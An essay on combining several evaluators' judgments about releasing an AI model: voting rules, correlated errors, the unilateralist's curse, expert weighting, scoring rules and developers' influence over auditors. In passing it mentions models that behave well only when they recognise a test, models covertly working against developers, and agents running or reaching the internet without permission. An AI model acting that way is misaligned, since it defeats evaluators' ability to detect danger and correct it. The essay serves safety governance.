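The weak point in the case for voting is the assumption that votes are statistically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming this just because the voters don't influence one another. Two evaluators who never talk may still rely on the same test, and if the model behaves well only because it recognises that test, both will wrongly judge it safe.

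At the extreme, all three evaluators always make the same mistakes. Every rule then passes 20% of dangerous models and blocks 20% of safe ones, just as a single evaluator would. For a case in between, suppose the shared evidence is misleading for one model in eight. Evaluators err 90% of the time on those models and 10% of the time on the rest, and their errors are independent given the evidence. Each still errs 20% of the time overall. Each cell in the table gives the share of dangerous models that the panel passes, followed by the share of safe models that it blocks.

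| Rule | Independent errors | Sometimes misleading evidence | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can block | 0.8% / 48.8% | 9.2% / 36.2% | 20% / 20% |
| Majority | 10.4% / 10.4% | 14.6% / 14.6% | 20% / 20% |
| Any one can clear | 48.8% / 0.8% | 36.2% / 9.2% | 20% / 20% |

Correlated errors weaken the veto most, letting through more than ten times as many dangerous models as independent errors would. Unanimous approval then reduces the odds of danger by a factor of about 7 instead of 64, so at stakes of 11 the panel should withhold the model even if everyone approves.

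Adding evaluators who use the same evidence doesn't help much. The majority's error rate falls from 14.6% with three evaluators to 13.1% with five, but it cannot fall below 12.5%, the share of models with misleading evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a jury theorem of this kind, in which large groups are better than small ones but still fallible. A new evaluator therefore helps more by running its own tests than by reviewing the developer's.

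Adding less accurate evaluators to a panel can make it worse, even if their errors are independent. If one evaluator is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right only 79% of the time, so the first evaluator does better alone.

### Votes against one's own evidence

These error rates hold if evaluators vote as their own evidence suggests, but even evaluators who want only the right decision may have a reason not to. When anyone can block a release, E's vote matters only if the other two approve. Suppose the stakes are 2 and E's test points to danger. E can reason that if its vote matters, there are two signs of safety and one of danger, which would bring the stakes down to 0.5. E therefore approves, against its own evidence. If everyone did this, the panel would approve every model and the votes would contain no information.

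Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, model jurors who think this way. They find that requiring a unanimous verdict to convict can lead to high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent person. Coughlan (2000) defends unanimity in reply, in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites that paper for the point that discussion before the vote can make strategic voting less likely.

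In the example, matching the rule to the stakes also solves the problem. If the stakes are between 4 and 64, the veto is the best rule. Two signs of safety and one of danger then leave the stakes above 1, so E has good reason to vote no.

Unanimity is less reassuring if someone may have bribed or pressured the whole panel. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses courts that face this danger, citing the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, as one that acquitted a defendant when its judges voted unanimously to convict. Suppose a captured panel of three always approves unanimously, while the members of an honest panel each err independently 20% of the time. If the chance of capture is above about 14%, a 2–1 vote for release is better evidence of safety than a 3–0 vote.

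### The unilateralist's curse

When several developers have similar systems, each can release its own, so in effect one developer's approval is enough, although nobody chose that rule. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous systems, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its system safe. The probability that at least one of them releases its system is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

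*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this as a general problem for groups in which each member can take a step that affects everyone. Even if every member is unbiased and cares only about the common good, the most optimistic one decides whether the step is taken. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who thought a few rabbits would do little harm and released them in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and only one of them had to think it was safe enough.

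In their model, each person's estimate of a step's value has a random, normally distributed error. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single person will take the harmful step with a probability of 16%, but with four people the probability that at least one does is about 50%. The risk grows because the highest estimate in a larger group tends to be more exaggerated. Condorcet's theorem favors larger groups because it concerns majority decisions, which depend on the typical estimate, and that becomes more reliable as the group grows. Shared mistakes make a majority vote less reliable, but they lower the risk when any one person can act. If all five developers relied on the same test, the chance of a dangerous release would be 10%, instead of the 41% expected if their errors were independent.

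If the five developers instead held a majority vote and all accepted the result, the chance of a dangerous release would fall to 0.9%. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen developer decide for all five would reduce it to 10%. Bostrom and colleagues give a real example of coordination. In 1974, American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and scientists agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the next year.

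Developers who can't coordinate can each demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, true values are normally distributed around zero, with the same spread as the errors in people's estimates. A person acting alone should go ahead if their estimate is above zero. That threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations for each of two people and 1 for each of four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* stresses that the unilateralist's curse mainly affects people who ignore the chance that they are wrong. But a developer can set the right threshold only if it knows roughly how many others could act, and a threshold doesn't stop a rival that ignores it.

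One objection to this advice is that many people who acted alone turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have opposed doing so. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record is unclear, but suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. Competing AI companies have commercial reasons to release their models, so excessive restraint seems less likely among them.

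A developer that withholds its model can't stop others from releasing theirs. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the release of *open weights*, the files that let anyone run and modify a model. If the developer withholds the weights, each group of users waits until the first of several routes to a substitute opens, such as theft or a competitor's release. If there are five independent routes, each with a constant chance of opening at any moment and an average wait of five years, the average wait for the first is one year.

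In the baseline case, skilled attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute for the weights, and defenders wait 1.43 years. After one year without release, 61% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute, so releasing the weights would have given access to the other 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. The larger gain for defenders doesn't show that release is better, because casual attackers, who have few other routes, would gain the most, and each of the four release policies Commey compares is best under some assumptions.

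The two mistakes also differ in how long they last. A developer can reverse a refusal later, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that once users have downloaded a model's weights, they can copy and modify them outside the developer's control.

The same arithmetic applies when several governments can each refuse a model. If five jurisdictions each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe model, the chance that at least one refuses is again 41%. This is a serious problem if a single refusal takes the model off the market everywhere, as the American directive against Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026. Bostrom and colleagues regard such vetoes as the same curse in reverse, and give the United Nations Security Council as an example.

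If each refusal applies only in the jurisdiction that issues it, the safe model remains available in 90% of the jurisdictions on average. But local refusals offer little protection against a dangerous model whose harm crosses borders. If each jurisdiction has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting such a model, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. National laws can therefore recreate the curse between countries, even if each country decides carefully.

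### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

So far, evaluators have voted only on whether to release the model, but they could also vote on the reasons. Suppose everyone agrees that the panel should withhold the model if and only if it is capable of serious harm and its safeguards are inadequate.

| | The model is capable of serious harm | Its safeguards are inadequate | Withhold the model |
|---|---|---|---|
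| Developer D | Yes | No | No |
| Outside evaluator E | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government institute G | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each evaluator is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the *discursive dilemma*. The panel can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and drawing the conclusion from the results, which here means withholding the model. It can also vote only on the conclusion, which means releasing the model.

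Suppose each of three evaluators misjudges each premise 20% of the time, with all errors independent. If both premises are true, a majority gets each one right 89.6% of the time, so premise voting detects the danger 80.3% of the time (0.896²). A single evaluator gets both premises right 64% of the time, so a majority vote on the conclusion detects the danger 70.5% of the time.

| True situation | Premise voting errs | Conclusion voting errs |
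|---|---|---|
| Both premises true, so the model is dangerous | 19.7% | 29.5% |
| One premise true, so it is safe | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Neither premise true, so it is safe | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Premise voting misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. In this example it can never be the more lenient procedure, because every evaluator who votes to withhold the model accepts both premises, so a majority for withholding is also a majority for each premise.

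When a safety case rests on several claims that must all hold, voting on each claim separately can lead a panel to release a model that most of its members consider unsafe. Suppose five evaluators vote on the claims that the model refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring catches misuse, and that thieves can't steal the weights. Three of the evaluators each doubt a different claim, and the other two doubt none. Each claim passes by four votes to one, so the panel releases the model even though three of the five consider it unsafe. Whoever divides the case into claims can therefore influence the outcome. A cautious panel could also vote on whether the model is safe overall and release it only if it passes both votes, but the panel would then withhold more safe models.

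According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which procedure is more accurate also depends on what the evaluators know. Voting on the conclusion may be better if they are good at overall judgments but poor at assessing the separate premises. The entry adds that being right for the right reasons can matter, as when a court has to justify its sentence. Voting on the premises also has a practical advantage, because the developer can learn from the votes whether to improve the safeguards.

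### What a yes or no leaves out

With an allowance of 5, G and E both vote to refuse, although G's expected loss is 5.95 and E's is 10.5. An expected loss of 500 would produce the same vote. The vote also doesn't show whether an evaluator refused because of its evidence, its values or its allowance.

Votes can even hide a danger that the evaluators' combined evidence would reveal. In the earlier example of two independent tests, each evaluator put the probability of danger at 9.2%, although their combined evidence supported a probability of just over 50%. If each evaluator refuses deployment only when their own estimate is above 10%, both approve, and giving them vetoes doesn't help because neither would use one.

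Sah and Stiglitz accept this loss of information because they assume that members of an organisation can't share everything they know, so each member reduces it to a single signal. The loss may be small. In simulations by Bostrom and colleagues, a majority vote among five people did almost as well as perfect knowledge. But the simulated people all had independent errors of the same typical size, so none of them held rare and decisive evidence that a majority could overrule.

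A panel can recover some of the information by asking more questions. If an evaluator's risk figure is between 0 and 1,000, the panel can ask whether it is above 500, then halve the remaining range with each further question. Ten answers are enough to find the figure to within 1.

### A mixture that everyone accepts

A panel may be able to find a plan that everyone accepts without learning all of their losses and limits. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study a panel that can use a lottery to choose among several options. Each party has its own losses and its own limit, and accepts a lottery if its expected loss is within that limit. The parties answer only yes or no to each proposed lottery.

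In one of their examples, converted here into losses from 0 to 10, at least one of three parties rejects every option:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Allowance | Lottery: 25%, 60%, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First party | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Second party | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2.75 |
| Third party | 8 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 6.8 |

But all three parties accept a lottery that selects option 1 with 25% probability, option 2 with 60% and option 3 with 15%. They don't need a common scale of losses, because each compares the lottery only with its own allowance.

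To find such a lottery, the panel proposes one and asks each party in turn whether it accepts. When a party refuses, the panel works out exactly which lotteries that party would accept. For example, the third party rejects option 2 and accepts option 3, so the panel can offer it lotteries between the two and keep halving the range until it finds that option 3 needs a probability of at least 12.5%. A few such thresholds determine all the lotteries the party accepts, because its expected loss changes in proportion to the probabilities. The panel then looks for a lottery that satisfies every party whose thresholds it has learned, and asks the others again.

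This procedure always ends with either a lottery that everyone accepts or proof that none exists. For *n* parties, *m* options and a precision of ε, it needs at most on the order of n² + n × m × log(1/ε) questions. Choo and colleagues also give a randomised method that can avoid learning most parties' limits when there are many parties and few options. For any method that is always correct, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of parties.

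When no lottery satisfies every party, some group of at most *m* parties has incompatible demands. With three options, the panel can therefore trace the deadlock to three parties or fewer. The sensible response is to add a new option, such as a release with stronger safeguards. The panel could instead settle for the lottery that the most parties accept, but finding it is computationally intractable in general, even for someone who knows everyone's losses and allowances.

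The method assumes that the parties judge plans by expected loss. Suppose an evaluator instead uses expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 1% of cases, with an allowance of 100. It accepts a plan with a certain loss of 100 and a plan with a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000, because both have an expected shortfall of 100. If a coin toss decides between the two plans, the chance of losing 1,000 is 0.05%, and the rest of the worst 1% of cases lose 100. The expected shortfall is then 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 100 = 145, so the evaluator rejects the coin toss, and its answers no longer follow the pattern that the search assumes.

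A lottery may also be hard to carry out. If the panel draws once and gets option 2, the third party must accept a plan it would have refused. Choo and colleagues suggest dividing the traffic instead, such as by sending 90% to a powerful but risky model and 10% to a safer one. This works for harms that occur request by request, but an attacker can keep trying. Even if only a random 10% of requests went to the risky model, someone who sent 50 would have a 99.5% chance of reaching it at least once. For an attack that needs only one successful request, the parties would have to judge the routing plan itself, whose risk is close to that of releasing the risky model to everyone.

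## Weighting evaluators and getting honest reports

Equal weights are also a choice. In the worked case they give an average expected loss of 5.85, so a panel with an allowance of 5 refuses the release. If the developer (D) has 60% of the weight and the outside evaluator (E) and the government institute (G) have 20% each, the average is 3.95 and the panel accepts. If E has the 60%, the average is 7.71. A panel that sets the weights after seeing the figures can often get the decision it wants, so it needs a method it can fix beforehand.

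### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to weight experts by performance is the *classical model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe its two scores, one for accuracy and one for precision. The procedure has five steps:

1. The organiser writes about ten *calibration questions* from the experts' own field. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't.
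2. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: one that the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance.
3. The *calibration score* measures accuracy. The three numbers create four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these shares by at least as much through bad luck.
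4. The *information score* measures precision. It is higher when the expert's distributions are more concentrated.
5. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The organiser then forms the linear pool of the experts' distributions with these weights.

To compute the calibration score, one takes the relative entropy of the observed shares from the expected ones and multiplies it by twice the number of questions. For a calibrated expert, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions, three experts might score as follows:

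| Expert | True answers in each of the four ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| Very overconfident | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |

Information scores vary much less than calibration scores, so calibration largely determines the weights. If only the first and last experts took part, and the last had twice the information score, the first would still get 99.6% of the weight. With a panel of three evaluators, the classical model may therefore give nearly all the weight to one of them.

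### Performance weights against equal weights

Cooke and Louis Goossens compared performance weights, equal weights and relying on the best expert alone in 45 studies. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of them and highest of the three in 27. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out that the comparison used the classical model's own scoring formula and the same questions that had determined the weights. Performance weights should do well on the questions used to set them.

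Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, addressed the second problem in 33 later studies. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weights did better in all but one study. They then set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, for every possible split. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, this would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times.

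On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted pool beat the equally weighted one because it was much more precise, although it was less well calibrated. That is a good trade for an engineer who needs a usable estimate of a corrosion rate, but a panel assessing catastrophic risks would probably prefer a wide range to a narrow one that leaves out the disaster.

Still, experts do seem to differ in lasting ways. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used a larger collection of 530 experts and 580 calibration questions to test whether good and bad scores were just luck. Randomly shuffling assessments among the members of each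 panel almost never produced differences as large as the real ones.

Their data also show that weights aren't the main source of improvement. Pooling the experts' whole distributions equally and then taking the median improved predictions by 46% over an equally weighted combination of their medians. Performance weights raised this to 65%. So a panel that asks for full distributions may get most of the benefit without scoring anyone. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that a few errors in expert point forecasts are so large that the average may never stabilize, however many experts one adds.

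Critics doubt that ten questions can identify a good expert. The table above supports them, since an expert whose 90% ranges miss four answers in ten still scores 0.10. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments. Weighting experts equally avoids the errors that come from scoring them on too few questions.

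Equal weights are a poor choice when some members of the panel are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to groups of language models answering test questions. Equal averaging and majority voting were competitive when all the models were strong, but became fragile when noisy ones joined. A panel of established evaluators is presumably more like the groups of strong models, but a panel that anyone can join may come to resemble the groups with noisy ones.

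### Questions with answers that arrive in time

No evaluator has a track record on AI catastrophes, and harmless releases build one very slowly. About 250 independent releases without a catastrophe would favour D's estimate of 0.1% over E's 1% by a factor of ten.

The panel could instead ask about nearer events, such as how many days outsiders will need to get around the safeguards, how many of 100 staged attacks the company's monitoring will catch, or how often models reached the internet without permission in last quarter's tests.

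The answer to even one such question can change the panel's decision. Suppose D gives a 10% probability that outsiders will bypass the safeguards within 30 days, E gives 50% and G gives 40%. The panel starts with equal weights and multiplies each evaluator's weight by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, as in Raiffa's formula for updating a linear pool. If the safeguards fail, the weights become 10%, 50% and 40%, and the average expected loss is 7.74. If they hold, the weights become 45%, 25% and 30%, and the average is 4.9. With an allowance of 5, the panel would refuse in the first case and accept in the second, even if no evaluator changed their estimate for a catastrophe.

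This makes the strong assumption that whoever is right about safeguards is also right about catastrophes. Some evidence suggests that calibration questions measure real expertise. In an experiment by Cooke and Goossens, teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better on technical questions than their students. But the questions came from the teachers' own subject. A skilled judge of how quickly hackers will break a filter may know little about whether a model has hidden goals, and may be accurate about ordinary quantities without being able to distinguish a probability of 0.1% from one of 1%.

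Near-term questions about AI also tend to have related answers. If a model is more capable than an evaluator expected, the evaluator will be surprised on hacking, biology and autonomy at once. By a standard formula from survey statistics, ten answers with a pairwise correlation of 0.3 give as much information about an average as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 2.7, independent answers. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction of this general kind for Cooke's calibration score.

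Finally, evaluators would have to make predictions that somebody can score. In its report on AI agents inside four companies, METR expected the robustness of possible "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, to "increase substantially in the coming months". That may well be right, but without a number and a date it can't be scored, so it can't justify giving METR's assessments more weight.

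### Evaluators who share evidence

Calibration scores assess evaluators one at a time, so they don't show whether two of them would make the same mistake. Suppose D, E and G are equally accurate, but G relies heavily on D's tests, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.8, while E's errors are independent. The average of D's and G's figures has 90% of the error variance of either figure alone. The most accurate weights are inversely proportional to the variances, so D and G together should get 53% of the weight, barely more than E's 47%. These weights raise the combined figure from 5.85 to 6.83, so a panel with an allowance of 6 would now refuse.

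Nobody has enough data to estimate how strongly real evaluators' errors are correlated. A panel can at least ask each evaluator to list its tests, its data and the developer claims it accepted without checking, and then give less weight to evaluators whose lists overlap. Shared methods should count as overlap, as well as shared data. The panel should judge overlap from the lists rather than from how closely the evaluators' risk estimates agree, since evaluators who worked separately may agree because they are right.

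A capacity, which gives every group of evaluators its own weight, can represent overlap more directly. The panel could give D and G together hardly more weight than either has alone. *Aggregation operators for the measurement of systemic risk* (Mezei and Sarlin, 2014) uses capacities in a related way to combine financial supervisors' judgments about connected parts of the financial system. But the number of weights to set grows quickly with the size of the panel. Three evaluators require six weights and ten require 1,022, not counting those for the empty group and the full panel.

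OpenAI's embedded assessors answer different questions. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers, METR looks for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models. They are less likely to repeat one another's mistakes than three reviewers of one report, but their conclusions are parts of one risk estimate, so averaging them would make no sense.

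### Reasons to exaggerate

So far the evaluators have reported what they believe. Suppose the allowance is 8, so that the average of 5.85 would permit the release, and E wants to stop it. If E doubles its reported probability of a catastrophe to 2%, its expected loss rises from 10.5 to 20.5, the average becomes 9.18, and the panel refuses the release. Any reported probability above about 1.65% would be enough.

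D can't undo this by exaggerating in the other direction, because a reported expected loss can't fall below 0 but can rise as high as 1,000. Even if D reports zero, the average is still 8.8. With the logarithmic pool, as shown earlier, D has the advantage because a tiny reported probability has a large effect.

Performance weights make exaggeration easier for whoever has earned them. If E has 60% of the weight and the others have 20% each, E can block the release by raising its probability from 1% to 1.05%, a change that nobody could prove dishonest.

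The median stays at 5.95 when E exaggerates, and the panel accepts. Hervé Moulin worked out in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980) which rules, like the median, are *strategy-proof*, meaning that nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting. He assumed that each person has an ideal result on a line, reports only that ideal, and likes a result less the further it moves from the ideal in either direction. He proved that if a strategy-proof rule treats everyone alike and never picks a result that everyone would agree to change, it must be the median of the reports and some fixed numbers, one fewer than there are people.

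With three evaluators, the rule therefore has two fixed numbers:

| Fixed numbers | Median of the five numbers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1.1 | Lowest figure |
| 0 and 1,000 | 5.95 | Ordinary median |
| 8 and 1,000 | 8 | 8, or the nearest figure between the median and the highest |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 10.5 | Worst-case rule |

The worst-case rule belongs to this family, but the average doesn't. The worst-case rule is also the only one of the four that keeps a panel's measure convex when the evaluators use convex measures.

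But the theorem assumes that an evaluator's ideal result is its honest figure. If E wants to stop the release, its ideal is 1,000, and under the worst-case rule it can get that result by reporting 1,000. The median withstands one such evaluator unless that evaluator holds the middle figure. For example, with an allowance of 5, G could get the release approved by reporting 4.9 instead of 5.95. Moulin also assumed that each evaluator's ideal is fixed. Evaluators who care about the truth would revise theirs if they saw the others' evidence, so they may have the same kind of reasons to misreport that arose with voting.

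### What scoring rules can do

A *proper scoring rule* rewards honesty. The evaluator reports a probability and, once the outcome is known, receives a penalty that is lowest on average if it reports the probability it actually believes. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

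Cooke's weights work similarly. Cooke and Colson (2015), in *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*, call them an "asymptotic strictly proper scoring rule", meaning that over many calibration questions, experts who want as much weight as possible do best by answering honestly. This incentive doesn't cover the question the panel cares about, so an evaluator can gain weight by answering the calibration questions honestly and then exaggerate the one estimate that matters.

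The panel could score that estimate too, but rare events make the incentive very weak. If E believes 1% and reports 2%, its expected Brier penalty rises by (0.02 − 0.01)² = 0.0001. Even if the largest possible penalty were $1 million, exaggerating would cost E only $100 on average. If D believes 0.1%, reporting zero would cost it $1 on average. A release is worth far more than either sum to the company.

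The *logarithmic score* penalizes reports of zero more heavily. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability reported for what happened, so it is infinite if D reports zero and a catastrophe occurs. D can avoid an infinite penalty by reporting one in a million. D's penalty after a catastrophe would then be 13.8, compared with 6.9 for an honest report, and D might no longer exist to be penalized.

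A worse problem is that if E's exaggeration blocks the release, nobody learns what would have happened, so E is not penalized. Yiling Chen and colleagues studied this problem in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011). For honest reporting to remain strictly the best strategy, the decision-maker must choose every option with some positive probability, including options that look bad, and scale up the scores of the unlikely ones. The panel might, for example, release 1% of the models it has rejected, chosen at random, and multiply those scores by 100. By E's own figures, this would add only 0.105 to the expected loss each time, but a government would probably find the policy hard to defend after a catastrophe.

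It is better to score forecasts of events that the decision doesn't affect, such as whether a hired team bypasses the safeguards before release. The panel can split the probability of a catastrophe into steps and score as many of them as possible. E might estimate a 50% chance that attackers bypass the safeguards, a 20% chance that an attack with the model's help then succeeds and a 10% chance that a successful attack becomes a catastrophe, which gives 1% overall. If E exaggerates the first step, it can soon expect a worse score. E could still double its estimate for the last step, which remains unscored, but it would have to defend a specific claim rather than just a total.

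### Access on the developer's terms

Scores and weights help little if the developer decides which evaluators the panel hears from. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information, usually through contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) similarly complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the company or by vendors it selects.

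Letting a developer choose which evaluation to publish can produce a misleading result even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If the developer can try them all and publish the most favourable result, it has a 67% chance of finding one that clears the model. If an outside body picks one of the same five by lot, the chance is 20%. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, along with disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors.

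METR has been unusually frank about how such pressures affected its own pilot. The four companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without anyone announcing its departure. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions but says its need for good relations with companies influenced its choices. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

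The silent exit is the hardest of these to correct for. Suppose 20% of assessments would turn out badly, and half of the companies with bad results leave before publication. Only 11% of the published assessments would then be bad, and readers couldn't tell that any were missing. Publishing the list of participants at the start would fix this by making departures visible.

Evaluators can depend on companies for access as well as money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have given it access to models and free use of them. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. In September 2026 the state's governor signed one law that sets standards for independent verification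 organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for more, including protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report. It also asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, and says that a company should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings.

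OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research handle redaction somewhat better than METR's pilot did. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers can draw their own conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion.

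A government evaluator doesn't depend on a company's goodwill to the same extent, but it has superiors. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, whose independence is supposed to be part of its value, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A panel that treats G as neutral should know who can pressure G and in which direction.

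### Publishing the evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results of evaluators' access useful. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their verdicts. She accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't also have to trust the evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. If a report contains only a verdict, readers can't tell whether the evaluator was careful or just friendly to the company, so companies can safely hire friendly evaluators.

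Brundage and colleagues are more doubtful about transparency. They argue that many details are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation, so the public has to rely on auditors who have seen them. Cotra concedes part of this. METR's Hugging Face report described its methods but not its prompts or code. The two sides disagree mainly about how settled the science is. An auditor can check a company's claims confidentially if everyone knows what would count as passing. Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove, so a confidential auditor would have little to report except personal judgment.

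Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes a middle course, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. If the developer and the evaluators each put a probability on every claim before the work began, the claims would also supply some of the missing calibration questions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would let a record of these forecasts and their results grow fairly quickly.

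Published evidence helps a panel combine judgments even if the evaluators are perfectly honest. The panel can see which evaluators relied on the same test, and can ask what new finding led E to double its estimate. If the evaluators record their estimates before reading one another's evidence, the panel can use those early estimates to score them and their later estimates to make the decision.
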